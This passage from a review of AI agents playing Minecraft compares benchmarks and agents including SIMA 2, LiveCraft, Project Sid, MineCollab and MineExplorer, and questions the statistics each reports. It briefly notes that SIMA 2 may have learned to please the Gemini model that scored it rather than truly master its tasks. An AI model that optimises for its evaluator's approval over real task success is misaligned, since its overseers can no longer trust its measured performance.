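HiSTEVE is a vision-language-action model with a planner above it. Tang and colleagues found that training the same network on menus and on the open world conflicted, partly because the mouse does different things in each. They gave the network separate symbols for the two kinds of mouse movement and two sets of the scaling factors that adjust each layer's signals. Without either change, the controller completed 41% of the short tasks. One change alone raised this to 57% or 62%, depending on the change, and both together raised it to 81%.

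The planner, GPT-4o, chooses each sub-goal from a list of things the controller can do. A small network with 1.4 billion parameters then uses the screen image to detect when the sub-goal is finished, because stopping too early leaves the job undone and stopping too late can waste materials. On a test set with equal numbers of finished and unfinished examples, this network was right 86% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 78% of the time. When the network suggests that the sub-goal is finished, the harness checks the image, for example to see whether the ingot is in the inventory, and decides whether to continue, try again or change the plan.

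On long tasks, HiSTEVE reached the final goal in 43% of games that involved gathering and crafting, 29% of those that involved exploring and remembering places, and 14% of those that required recovery from a problem such as a broken tool. JARVIS-VLA succeeded in 7% of the gathering and crafting games and less often in the other two kinds. HiSTEVE can make an iron pickaxe starting with an empty inventory.

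Tang and colleagues attribute much of the success to the harness. The same controller reached 10.7% of final goals when it handed back control after a fixed time, and 25% with the full harness. All the rates in that comparison are multiples of 1/28, so the difference may be only 3 successes against 7 in 28 games, which could easily be luck. The failures are more informative. The agent sometimes put part of a recipe in the grid and then could not continue, or found a useful place and could not get back to it. It also used up its time on repeated attempts to recover.

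### SIMA 2: Minecraft as an unfamiliar game

All these controllers learned from recordings of Minecraft. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) at Google DeepMind instead trained an agent on seven other commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky, and three simpler worlds made for research, then tested it in Minecraft.

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Google model. It receives video in 720p resolution and no hidden game data, and writes its actions as text that software converts into mouse movements and presses of 96 keys. It learned from three sources:

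- **Human play.** In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another carried them out, so that the words came before the actions.
- **Written reasoning.** The larger Gemini Pro added thoughts and dialogue to a small number of good recordings, so that SIMA 2 would learn to connect reasoning with movement.
- **Practice.** Reinforcement learning rewarded SIMA 2 for completing tasks that software could check.

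The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from MineDojo, covering combat, harvesting and the tech tree, each with 15 different starting conditions. SIMA 2 completed 26 kinds, though not in every attempt, including harvesting coal and fighting skeletons. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2's average success rate was over ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's.

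People who played video games but had never played Minecraft succeeded in about 19% of first attempts at 16 of the tasks. The SIMA Team warns against reading much into the comparison, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly. SIMA 2 was also less new to the game than these players were. It had never practised Minecraft, but Gemini's original training had included information about the game. ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, is a better test of playing an unfamiliar game. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten points there too. New human players succeeded in about 32% of attempts at a selection of the ASKA tasks.

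The Gemini models' existing knowledge was not enough for them to play the games well. Without the extra training on games, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the training worlds and Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even after the team had refined their prompts. The training also lowered SIMA 2's score on a mathematics test by about 15% and on a science test by 20%, relative to the original model's scores. The team calls these losses modest, but they are large enough to matter for a model that also has to plan. In some demonstrations, the team used Gemini Pro to plan and to instruct SIMA 2.

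### How SIMA 2 trains itself

SIMA 2 can also learn a new game without recordings of human play. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that seems achievable. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes a cycle in which one version's scored attempts help train the next.

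The SIMA Team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed set of tasks, such as putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of them, but ended above 50 points on all of them, with a higher average than experienced human players. However, Gemini scored both the practice and the final attempts, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. In a second test, whose result did not depend on Gemini's scoring, SIMA 2 practised tasks that Gemini set and then followed a person's instructions through ASKA's tech tree. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than it had before.

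The team reports this kind of self-training in ASKA and in worlds generated by another model, but not in Minecraft. They also say SIMA 2 still performs poorly on very long tasks, precise control and remembering what happened earlier. Its memory is short because a longer one would slow its reactions.

### Long tasks in November 2026

The newest evidence comes from *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which tested four general-purpose models with no special training in controlling games: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-flash. Each model can ask for a screenshot, or hold keys and move the mouse for up to 20 seconds of game time. The game keeps running while the model thinks, as it does in *Mine Odyssey*, and no keys are held down during that time.

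The standard set has 29 tasks. Eight are stages on the way to the Ender Dragon, and the agent starts each with suitable equipment. One is the whole game, starting from an empty inventory, with a ten-hour limit. The other 20 are player-made maps, such as mazes and obstacle courses. Software reads the game state and awards points for milestones, and an agent solves a task only if it reaches all of them.

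No agent solved any of the 29. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 30 points out of 100 on the eight stages and 33 on the whole game. It reached 77 on the stage about stone tools and food, as did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. No agent scored above 20 on the stages about iron tools, diamonds or the Nether, and all scored zero on the last two, opening the End portal and fighting the dragon.

Xie and colleagues then changed the interface and paused the game while the model generated each response. Their basic tools replace screenshots with text and key presses with commands such as "mine this block". They also keep a map and notes. The macro tools add privileged state, meaning game data that a player can't normally see, and ready-made routines for finding routes, gathering, crafting and fighting the dragon. Each agent had one attempt at each task.

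| Interface | Game while the model thinks | Opus 5.5, average score on the stages | Opus 5.5, stages solved | GPT-6 Astra, average score on the stages | GPT-6 Astra, stages solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and keyboard | Runs | 30.3 | 0 of 8 | 11.5 | 0 of 8 |
| Screen and keyboard | Pauses | 38.4 | 0 of 8 | 15.8 | 0 of 8 |
| Basic tools | Runs | 51.2 | 2 of 8 | 28.6 | 0 of 8 |
| Basic tools | Pauses | 81.0 | 5 of 8 | 75.7 | 4 of 8 |
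| Macro tools | Runs | 98.9 | 7 of 8 | 80.6 | 5 of 8 |
| Macro tools | Pauses | 94.1 | 6 of 8 | 87.2 | 5 of 8 |

The same model went from solving none of the stages to solving most of them. Opus 5.5 also killed the dragon in its attempt at the whole game with macro tools and pauses. Slow thinking explains little of the gap, because pausing the game added only 8 points when Opus 5.5 used the screen.

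To find out whether seeing or acting was the problem, Xie and colleagues changed each separately, with the game pausing. These are the scores for Opus 5.5:

| | Keyboard and mouse | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 38.4 | 32.6 |
| Text | 38.6 | 81.0 |

Replacing screenshots with text, or key presses with commands such as "mine", did not help on its own, but the two changes together doubled the score. A reliable "mine" command is little use if the agent cannot find the block in a screenshot to point to it, and an agent that knows the block's location from text still has to aim at it when using the keyboard. The other models gained more from text alone, but Opus 5.5 did better with both text and screenshots. It scored 55.8 with the keyboard when it had screenshots and text giving its position, health, inventory and the block it was aiming at.

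Memory may be another obstacle. Agents using the screen in real time earned almost two thirds of their points on the stages during the first quarter of a run, and 13 of the 32 runs reached no milestone. Agents with basic tools, which store a map and notes, kept making progress.

Another reason for GPT-6 Astra's low scores with the screen interface is that it stopped early. It ended all 16 of its attempts at the stages using this interface with most of the time left, while reporting that the task was incomplete. When it played for the full ten hours with basic tools and pauses, it scored 43 on the whole game, about the same as the other models.

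Better tools helped only with some tasks. On maps that need quick reactions, such as obstacle courses with difficult jumps, the average score was at most 5 with every interface while the game kept running. The macro tools helped much less on the players' maps than on the stages, because their routines cover gathering and crafting but not mazes or puzzles.

None of these agents had a trained controller. VPT made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its games after reinforcement learning, while the models in *LiveCraft* scored at most 20 on the stage about iron tools. The tests differ, but VPT, a 2022 network trained for this task, seems to have been better at it than the general-purpose models of late 2026. HiSTEVE has a trained controller, but its planner is GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Neither paper tests a current model as the planner for a trained controller with only the screen as input. Such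 a test could show how much of the remaining difficulty is in the planning.

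## Several agents in one world, 2024 to 2026

The agents described so far mostly played alone. Several agents in one world can split up a long task, as the four Gemini agents of Faldor and colleagues did, but they also have more to plan. In an example from *Collaborating Action by Action*, four agents have to make a baked potato, a cake, a cookie and a rabbit stew. They have to agree who makes what, or two of them might make the same dish. There is only enough milk for one cake, and they can't all use the furnace at once. An agent that has a recipe may have to explain it to the one doing the cooking. These decisions depend on what information and items the other agents have and what they are about to do, so a list of recipes isn't enough to make them.

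### Project Sid: up to 1,000 agents

The largest experiments came early. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) at the company Altera ran groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft to see whether they would develop something like a society.

The agents use a design called PIANO, in which ten modules run at the same time and at different speeds. The modules handle functions including memory, goals, speech and movement, and share one record of the agent's state. Separate modules can produce contradictory outputs. If one agent asks another for a pickaxe, the second agent's speech module might generate a yes while its action module starts exploring. The first agent then tries to mine with a pickaxe it never received. To keep speech and action consistent, PIANO has a cognitive controller that makes the main decisions from a condensed version of the shared record and passes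 them to the other modules.

The experiments with proper comparisons were fairly small. In one, 30 agents spent 20 minutes in a village with the shared goal of making it efficient. Each agent set itself a new sub-goal every few seconds, and GPT-4o later inferred the agents' roles from these sub-goals. Most agents settled into a role such as farmer, miner or guard, and acted accordingly. Farmers gathered seeds, for example, and guards crafted fences. Without the module that keeps track of other agents, the roles were more alike and did not last. The team ran each version three times. However, the prompt included what the other agents were doing and an instruction to keep the current sub-goal unless it had already been achieved. Some of the variety and persistence that Ahn and colleagues call autonomous therefore came from the prompt.

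In another experiment, a written constitution required 25 agents to put 20% of their inventory into a community chest at set times. Three more agents campaigned for higher or lower taxes, and another organised a vote halfway through. The team ran each condition four times. Before the vote the agents contributed about 20%, although no one enforced the rule. In one run with campaigners against taxes, the vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and contributions fell to 9%. When the researchers kept the constitution fixed, contributions stayed the same. This is good evidence that the agents follow a written rule and that campaigners can change their votes. The researchers wrote the first constitution, the voting procedure and the campaigners' opinions, so the experiment does not show that agents would invent such institutions.

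The claims about culture come from a single run with 500 agents and no comparison. Twenty of the agents started as priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, with instructions to convert others. Ahn and colleagues counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, which would include an agent that used either term while declining to convert. The number of converts was still rising after two hours. Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the server and left some agents unresponsive, so the team did not analyse them.

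### MINDcraft's commands and prompts

MINDcraft began as open-source software for casual play, and its developers later adapted it for research. (MineCEraft, a later benchmark, also uses it.) It gives a language model 47 commands built on Mineflayer:

- Queries such as `!inventory` and `!nearbyBlocks` return information. The agent has to ask for most of what it knows about its surroundings.
- Actions such as `!collectBlocks` and `!smeltItem` work like Voyager's primitives. The command `!givePlayer("randy", "oak_log", 4)` finds the other player, walks there and hands over four logs.
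- `!getCraftingPlan` lists the missing materials and every crafting step in order.
- `!newAction` has the model write JavaScript for anything the other commands don't cover, such as an unusual building.
- `!startConversation` and `!endConversation` control the chat. Only two agents can talk at a time, so larger teams have to switch between conversations.

These commands handle nearly all the movement and much of the recipe planning, so that the tests can focus on cooperation. The prompt contains the agent's goal, its inventory, the list of commands, a summary of earlier events and a few example conversations similar to the current one. It also includes an instruction not to promise an action without giving the command for it. PIANO's controller addresses the same mismatch between what an agent says and what it does.

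### MineCollab: cooking, crafting and construction

*Collaborating Action by Action* uses MINDcraft for MineCollab, a benchmark with teams of two to five agents. In the cooking tasks, the team makes several dishes on a farm that has all the ingredients. In the crafting tasks, the agents start with different materials and have to make one item. In the construction tasks, they follow a blueprint, but no agent has all the materials and tools. The table gives success rates for cooking and crafting, and average similarity to the blueprint for construction.

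| Model | Cooking | Crafting | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 47% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 17% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 36% | 16% | 19% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| The same 8-billion model, fine-tuned | 18% | 28% | 20% |

The researchers fine-tuned the small model on successful runs by the 70-billion-parameter model. The small model then outperformed the larger one at crafting, which suggests that much of its earlier failure probably came from a lack of training in how to use the commands and conversations.

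In one crafting task, two agents, Andy and Jill, failed to make a campfire even though they had everything they needed between them. Andy had the crafting plan and 32 sticks, while Jill had coal but could not see the plan. Andy could have finished the task by asking for the coal, but only told Jill that they could now make the campfire. Jill concluded that they still needed charcoal and started making some. In a cooking task, Andy asked Jill for sugar cane that Bob had collected, then went to look for more even though there was none left in the world. On building sites, agents sometimes tore down a layer of stone that another agent had just placed.

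Success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five. Some decline is expected if each agent makes its own dish, since the whole task fails if any one dish does. But if the agents' chances were independent, a 90% success rate for two would imply about 77% for five (0.9<sup>2.5</sup>). The rest of the drop suggests that the agents got in each other's way or failed to share information, perhaps partly because only two could talk at once.

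### How much did explaining a plan cost?

The paper's best-known finding is that performance fell by as much as 15% when agents had to communicate detailed plans. To test this, the researchers withheld recipes or crafting plans from some agents. The paper reports that this hurt every model, but its detailed results are less uniform. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | All four |
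|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, no recipes withheld | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 60% |
| Cooking, withheld from one agent | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 50% |
| Cooking, withheld from both agents | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 46% |
| Crafting, full plan | 12 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 50% |
| Crafting, partial plan | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 45% |

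Across the four models combined, success fell by about 15 percentage points in cooking and 5 in crafting. GPT-4o did better at cooking when both agents lacked recipes, but this may be chance, since there were only six tasks. It may also have learned how to bake a potato in training, in which case it didn't need to request the recipe.

At least for Llama 3.3, changing the prompt mattered more than withholding part of the plan, which made no difference. With the full prompt, the model succeeded in 36% of the crafting tasks. Removing either the summary of earlier events or the example conversations cut this to 12%, and removing communication cut it to zero. MineCollab's scores therefore measure how well a model cooperates when given these particular prompts and commands, and a weak score may be a poor guide to what it could do with different ones.

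### Paying for each message

Agents also lose building time when they stop to answer questions. *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a gate to MINDcraft that determines whether a problem is worth a message. Each agent keeps a private record of its inventory, task, position and recent results. The software updates this record only after checking what happened. Agents post messages on a public board in a fixed format, such as a request for a material or a reply that none is available.

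The gate acts only when the software detects a problem, such as a missing material. Rules settle the obvious cases. For the others, the software gives five features a value from 0 to 3 and calculates

```
S = 4C + 2R + 2I − 2L − H
```

C is how much of the building depends on the blocked step, R is how easily a teammate could help, and I is how much delay the problem would cause elsewhere. L is how easily the agent could fix the problem alone, and H rises after failed requests. With the paper's thresholds, the agent handles the problem itself if S is 4 or less and asks for help if S is 8 or more. A language model decides the cases in between.

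Suppose an agent lacks planks for a minor wall (C = 1), and a teammate nearby has some to spare (R = 2). The agent has logs and a crafting table close by (L = 2), and the delay affects no one else. The score is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, so the agent makes the planks without asking. If no one answers a request, the agent goes back to solving the problem alone or skips that part of the building for now.

The experiment used 200 construction tasks for two or three agents, with GPT-4o as the model. In the table, completion measures how closely what the agents built matches the blueprint.

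| Version | Completion | Actions | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINDcraft with free conversation | 21.5% | 184 | 78 |
| Separate private and public records, no gate | 23.3% | 172 | 66 |
| Separate records, rules only | 27.5% | 156 | 51 |
| Separate records, rules and score | 31.4% | 141 | 14 |
| Full system, with the language model for unclear cases | 32.8% | 134 | 11 |

Almost all the gain came without asking a language model when to talk. When Jian and colleagues sent every problem to the model instead, completion was 30.5%, slightly worse than with the rules and score alone. The experiment is evidence for a better harness, but it provides little evidence on whether GPT-4o can judge when a message is worthwhile. The software also carries out the repairs: it tries crafting, then smelting, then gathering. It uses information on how materials are spread across the team, which agents would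 otherwise have to ask for.

The tasks also favoured agents that held back from asking for help. In a quarter of them the agent could easily fix the problem itself, and in another quarter the researchers made sure that asking would fail. On MINDcraft's standard tasks, where the agents had enough materials from the start, the gain was smaller, from 31.1% to 35.7%.

### When the world does not wait

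Conversation is more expensive still if the game keeps running. In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) set 634 tasks in which the agents have different tools, speeds and ranges of sight and must act within seconds. They build a shelter before lava, snow or water arrives, mine blocks that soon vanish, or fight a boss. The researchers compared a team with one planner to a team whose members plan separately and negotiate. They also wrote a scripted planner with full information about the coming events. These are the success rates with GPT-5.1:

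| Task | One planner, game pauses | One planner, game runs | Separate planners, game pauses | Separate planners, game runs | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 42% | 15% | 24% | 2% | 91% |
| Vanishing blocks | 62% | 5% | 54% | 0% | 80% |
| Boss | 28% | 6% | 40% | 3% | 59% |

Each call to the model took about 20 seconds, and a block vanished after 33 seconds on average, so the results when the game kept running during calls mostly measure speed. The columns with pauses are better evidence about planning, though negotiation still used up part of the time limit. Even with pauses, the best team fell well short of the script, which had information that the agents had to discover.

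### Do some models cooperate better than others?

To compare the models themselves, researchers need to keep the messages and prompts the same. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models in ALEM, a survival game they built for research, with mining, crafting and combat. Each team consisted of copies of one model. ALEM scores ordinary progress separately from coordination, such as two agents striking the same target at the same moment.

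On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% of the possible points for ordinary progress and 17.5% for coordination. GPT-5.4 was nearly as good at ordinary progress, with 11.8%, but earned only 4.2% for coordination. Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, earned 5.9% and 9.5%. Skill at the game is therefore at least partly separate from skill at cooperating. All three models used the same interface, so this difference comes from the models themselves.

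Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell to 5.3%, while its ordinary score fell only to 11.6%. This fits the gating result, in which most messages were unnecessary but a few mattered. Gemini's messages dealt with timing more often (36%) than those of Gemma 4 31B (22%), a weaker cooperator. Coordination also depended on the prompt. Gemma 4 31B scored 8.8% with ALEM's cooperation rules and hints in its prompt, and 0.7% with only the rules of the underlying game.

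All six mixed-model teams scored lower for coordination than the average for the same models in single-model teams, by 3.3 points on average. *AgentWorld* (2026), which tests teams in a simulated online role-playing game, reports a similar weakness. The best of four models completed 52% of the tasks, and only about a third of its agents' actions contributed to success.

Training may improve cooperation more than further changes to the prompt. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, gave each agent a small network that estimates the hidden state of the task and predicts what the agent's partner will do next. Training corrects these estimates using the true state of the game, but during play each agent has only its own observations and the messages it has received. In Minecraft tasks such as building a bridge from both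 sides of a gap, agents with this network did better than agents trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but without the network.

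## Tests of planning with hidden steps, 2023 to 2026

An agent that crafts an iron pickaxe may just be repeating the steps from memory. Researchers have tried to separate memory from planning by changing the recipes, supplying them, and choosing tasks that need few recipes but leave some steps unstated.

### How well models remember recipes

Language models recall recipes most reliably for the items that researchers test most often. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) tested how well Codex, the model behind DEPS, recalled recipes. Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of all items and for 81% of the 37 items that lead up to diamond tools. The figures fell to 55% and 69% when the quantities also had to be right. Codex also invented requirements for 42% of all items, but for only 8% of those 37. A pickaxe is therefore a poor goal for testing planning separately from memory.

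### Changing the recipes

Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, altered Minecraft's crafting recipes so that a memorised chain would fail. They compared Voyager with their own agent, ADAM, which learns what each action requires by experiment:

1. ADAM tries an action several times while holding every kind of item it has seen so far, and records what it used up and what it obtained.
2. GPT-4 Turbo guesses from these records which items the action requires.
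3. ADAM removes one of those items at a time and tries again. If the action still works, it did not need that item.

For example, the model might predict that making planks requires a log and a crafting table. The action still works without the table but not without the log, so ADAM keeps only the log as a requirement. Letters replace the action names, so the model cannot infer an action's effect from a name like `craftPlanks`.

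The table shows how many steps each agent took to get its first item of each kind, with the number of successful runs out of three.

| Agent | Recipes | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Normal | 8 (3) | 10 (3) | 27 (3) | 113 (2) |
| Voyager | Changed | 95 (2) | 152 (2) | Never | Never |
| ADAM | Normal | 23 (3) | 33 (3) | 53 (3) | 68 (3) |
| ADAM | Changed | 28 (3) | 52 (3) | 94 (3) | 109 (2) |

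Voyager took about 12 times as long to make a wooden tool with the changed recipes, which suggests that it had relied heavily on memory. But the comparison with ADAM was not entirely fair. Voyager's crafting routine reports which ingredients are missing, and Yu and Lu kept these messages even where they might describe the old recipes, an error that would hinder a person too. ADAM could also start each experiment with any items it had already discovered, so it did not have to gather iron again for each one.

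Another of their experiments avoids both problems. The team had different language models guess requirements from ADAM's records and counted how often ADAM reached the right answer. With normal recipes, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led to the right answer in 23 of 35 cases, and in 27 after the team fine-tuned it on questions about Minecraft recipes. With changed recipes, it did so in 16 cases before fine-tuning and 15 after, so knowing more recipes helped only when the game still used them. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model, led to the right answer in all 35 cases with either set of recipes, so it could work out the requirements from evidence.

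### Supplying the recipes, or doing without them

*Plancraft* lets the agent look up recipes. The agent receives the necessary materials along with some irrelevant items, and has up to 30 actions to craft one item. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, completed 26% of the tasks from memory and 67% when it could search for the exact recipe. On the hardest tasks, its success rate rose from 2% to 31%. Much of its trouble therefore came from not knowing the ingredients or where to place them in the crafting grid, but it still failed a third of the tasks when it could look up the recipe. An ordinary search program can solve all of these tasks. When Llama succeeded using recipes, it took about four more actions on average than that program.

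In another 17% of the problems, a necessary material is missing and the correct response is to declare the task impossible. Llama 3.3 had an F1 score of 71 out of 100 at identifying these problems with the recipe search and 45 without it. The smaller Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, declared tasks impossible too often. Its success rate on solvable tasks fell from 22% to 12% when it had that option.

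Hill, Liu and colleagues (2023) left crafting out of *MinePlanner*. Its 45 tasks involve moving, collecting and building in a flat world where the player needs no tools. They tested classical planners, programs that receive an exact description of the world and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They did not test a language model.

The two main planners had two hours and 250 gigabytes of memory for each task. One solved five of the 45 tasks and the other solved three, all of them easy versions. The main obstacle was the number of objects in the world, not the length of the plans. In the hard version of a task about collecting one log, a person needed only five actions, but the world contained more than 1,000 objects and neither planner could finish processing the description. A human player ignores nearly all of those objects without thinking. A language model might do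 so too, but Hill and colleagues provide no evidence on that.

### MineExplorer: removing the game's own rules

In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to remove tasks that depend on knowing Minecraft and keep those that depend on common sense. They began with 3,382 short tasks from MCU, the benchmark of small skills. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether someone who had never played the game could work out how to do each one, which left 1,497 tasks (44%). Fighting a zombie, smelting iron and trading with a villager were kept, while making a piston, brewing a potion and building a Nether portal were removed.

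The filter is fairly loose. Its instructions give mining diamond ore as an example of common sense, although this requires an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. An agent that remembers the tech tree therefore still has some advantage.

Ju and colleagues then combined these tasks into chains of up to four steps, in which some steps must come before others. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, did the work in a group chat:

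1. The task selector received ten random tasks and chose between one and four that fit together. It wrote an instruction that left some of the necessary steps unstated.
2. The scene designer wrote commands to build a suitable place in the game, then looked at the result.
3. The milestone agent wrote a test for each step.
4. The Minecraft expert checked the scene against a wiki and flagged anything that required special knowledge of the game.
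5. The validator checked that the order of the steps made sense and that the tests matched them.

A step counts as hidden if the goal requires it but it is not in the instruction. Getting a pickaxe before mining a block would count, but walking to a visible target would not.

The agents produced 1,039 chains. People watched a recording of Opus 4.6 attempting each one and rejected any with a poor scene, a wrong order of steps or a faulty test. They kept 813: 260 with one step, 254 with two, 145 with three and 154 with four. When a single agent did all the construction work, 44% passed, compared with 78% for the five agents.

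Some of the steps may be less hidden than the design suggests. In both games that the paper describes in detail, the instruction seems to name the main steps. One instruction asks the agent to find some blue blocks, then find the brown blocks nearby and mine one. The other asks it to mine coal and then trade with a villager for an iron helmet.

### Keys, frames and milestones

The agent sees the screen and replies with a short thought and an action. The action lists which keys to press and how many degrees to turn the view. The game then advances by a tenth of a second. An attempt can last 1,800 actions, or three minutes of play. The agent has no trained controller, so the language model has to aim and walk by itself.

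The agent also receives up to 20 earlier frames. Opus 4.6 completed 41% of all tasks with this setting, but only 23% with a single frame. With 50 frames it completed 38%, perhaps because the older frames distracted it.

Software checks the milestones by reading the game state. For a crafting or mining step, it looks for the item in the inventory. For a fight, it checks that no creatures of the kind being fought remain in a wide area around the scene. For a search, it checks that the player is near the target and roughly facing it. The suggested limits are 16 blocks and 60 degrees, so an agent can pass without having noticed the target.

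Ju and colleagues compared the tests with human ratings of Opus 4.6. The ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5 when the agent had passed every milestone and below 3 when it had passed none. The comparison shows that the tests are roughly right, but it doesn't measure how often they misjudge a single step.

### Measuring difficulty

The benchmark also gives each task a difficulty score, based on 14 capabilities. Five concern perception, such as judging space or checking the inventory. Three concern reasoning, and six are physical actions such as moving and crafting. A language model marks which capabilities each step requires. The paper writes the formula with matrices, but it amounts to this:

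```
d = √( Σ k(s, c)² / (14 n) )
```

Here n is the number of steps. For a step s and a capability c, k(s, c) is the number of steps that require c among s and all the steps that must come before it. The sum covers every step and every capability.

Suppose the agent has to craft a pickaxe (step 1) and then use it to mine some coal (step 2). Crafting requires checking the inventory, reasoning about cause and effect, and the crafting action. Mining requires judging space, reasoning about cause and effect, moving and collecting. The counts for step 2 include step 1, because it has to come first:

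| Capability | k for step 1 | k for step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the inventory | 1 | 1 |
| Cause and effect | 1 | 2 |
| Crafting | 1 | 1 |
| Judging space | 0 | 1 |
| Moving | 0 | 1 |
| Collecting | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 3 | 9 |

The score is √(12/28), or about 0.65. If the agent already had a pickaxe and could do the two steps in either order, step 2 would count only its own four capabilities, and the score would be √(7/28), or 0.5. The formula therefore rates a task as harder when one step depends on another. It does not include distance, so coal ten blocks away counts the same as coal a hundred blocks away. Success rates do fall as the score rises, and for most models they drop by around half between the easiest and hardest tasks.

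### Scores on one to four steps

The table shows how often a selection of the 18 models reached the final goal.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps | All multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 20.1% | 13.8% | 5.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
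| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 27.3% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 1.8% |

If Opus 4.6 completed each step 77.7% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish 60% of two-step tasks, 47% of three-step tasks and 36% of four-step tasks. That averages to about 50% across the benchmark's 254 two-step, 145 three-step and 154 four-step tasks. Opus 4.6 actually finished 23.9%, far fewer than the extra steps alone would lead us to expect.

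The same calculation for GPT-5.4 predicts 10%, not far from its actual 7.6%. GPT-5.4 passed 43% of individual milestones in the multi-step tasks, slightly more than the 40% it passed in the one-step tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 78% in the one-step tasks but only 55% in the multi-step tasks. Longer tasks thus appear to lower the milestone pass rate mainly for the stronger models. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 passed only the easiest milestones, which stay easy in a longer task.

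Some of the tasks must be very easy. When Llama 3.2 completed a one-step task, it took 14 actions on average, or 1.4 seconds of play. Roughly a quarter of the one-step tasks may require little more than turning round or hitting something close by. Opus 4.6 averaged only 107 actions, or about 11 seconds, on the multi-step tasks it completed. The scenes are small and successful attempts are usually short, although Ju and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of sustained exploration.

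### Why the agents failed

People also reviewed the milestones that Opus 4.6 missed. Navigation was the most common problem. The agent also failed to gather resources, failed to carry out actions and pursued the wrong goal, with the last two each making up about 10%. In the task with the coal and the villager, the agent tried to mine the coal after two seconds but did not get it, then walked away and lost its direction.

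Pursuing the wrong goal is the closest of these to a planning mistake, and it was fairly rare. Agents may therefore have scored low on longer tasks more because they got lost between steps than because they missed a hidden one. The prompt may have made them more likely to get lost. Its examples show an agent sprinting off to find a cave, and it ends with a reminder to sprint in open areas, although the designers were told to keep each scene within about 20 blocks of the starting point.

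Ju and colleagues conclude that models are better at perceiving the world than at reasoning about it. Opus 4.6 scored 62% for perception and 55% for reasoning. But a milestone that requires both skills counts equally toward both scores. The difference shows that the agent failed more often at steps labelled as needing reasoning, and those steps could also be harder in other ways.

They also report that larger models and models that reason at length before answering were not consistently better. This rests mostly on four versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba:

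| Version | Standard | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| 235 billion parameters | 10.6% | 8.1% |

All four were near the bottom of the ranking and completed less than 3% of the multi-step tasks, so their scores could show little benefit from better planning. A model that cannot steer the player to the target will gain little from thinking longer about the plan. Among Anthropic's 4.5 models, overall scores did rise with size class, from 15.5% for Haiku to 18.8% for Sonnet and 27.3% for Opus.

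Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, also chose the tasks, built the scenes and wrote the tests. The human reviewers then judged each task by watching Opus 4.6 attempt it, which may have made them more likely to keep the tasks it did well on. Ju and colleagues respond that people checked the tasks and that fixed rules decide the scores. These measures reduce the risk of bias but do not rule it out.

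The scores are also out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Neither of these two models solved a stage of LiveCraft using the screen and keyboard, though LiveCraft's tasks are much longer than the ones in these tests.

### MineNPC-Task: requests from players

In MineExplorer, the agent has to work out what its surroundings require. When a person asks for help, the agent may instead lack information that only that person has. For *MineNPC-Task*, a project at Microsoft, Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 44 requests from experienced players who were playing alongside an agent. The requests include fetching a pickaxe from a named chest, harvesting wheat to make bread, and building a sand pyramid.

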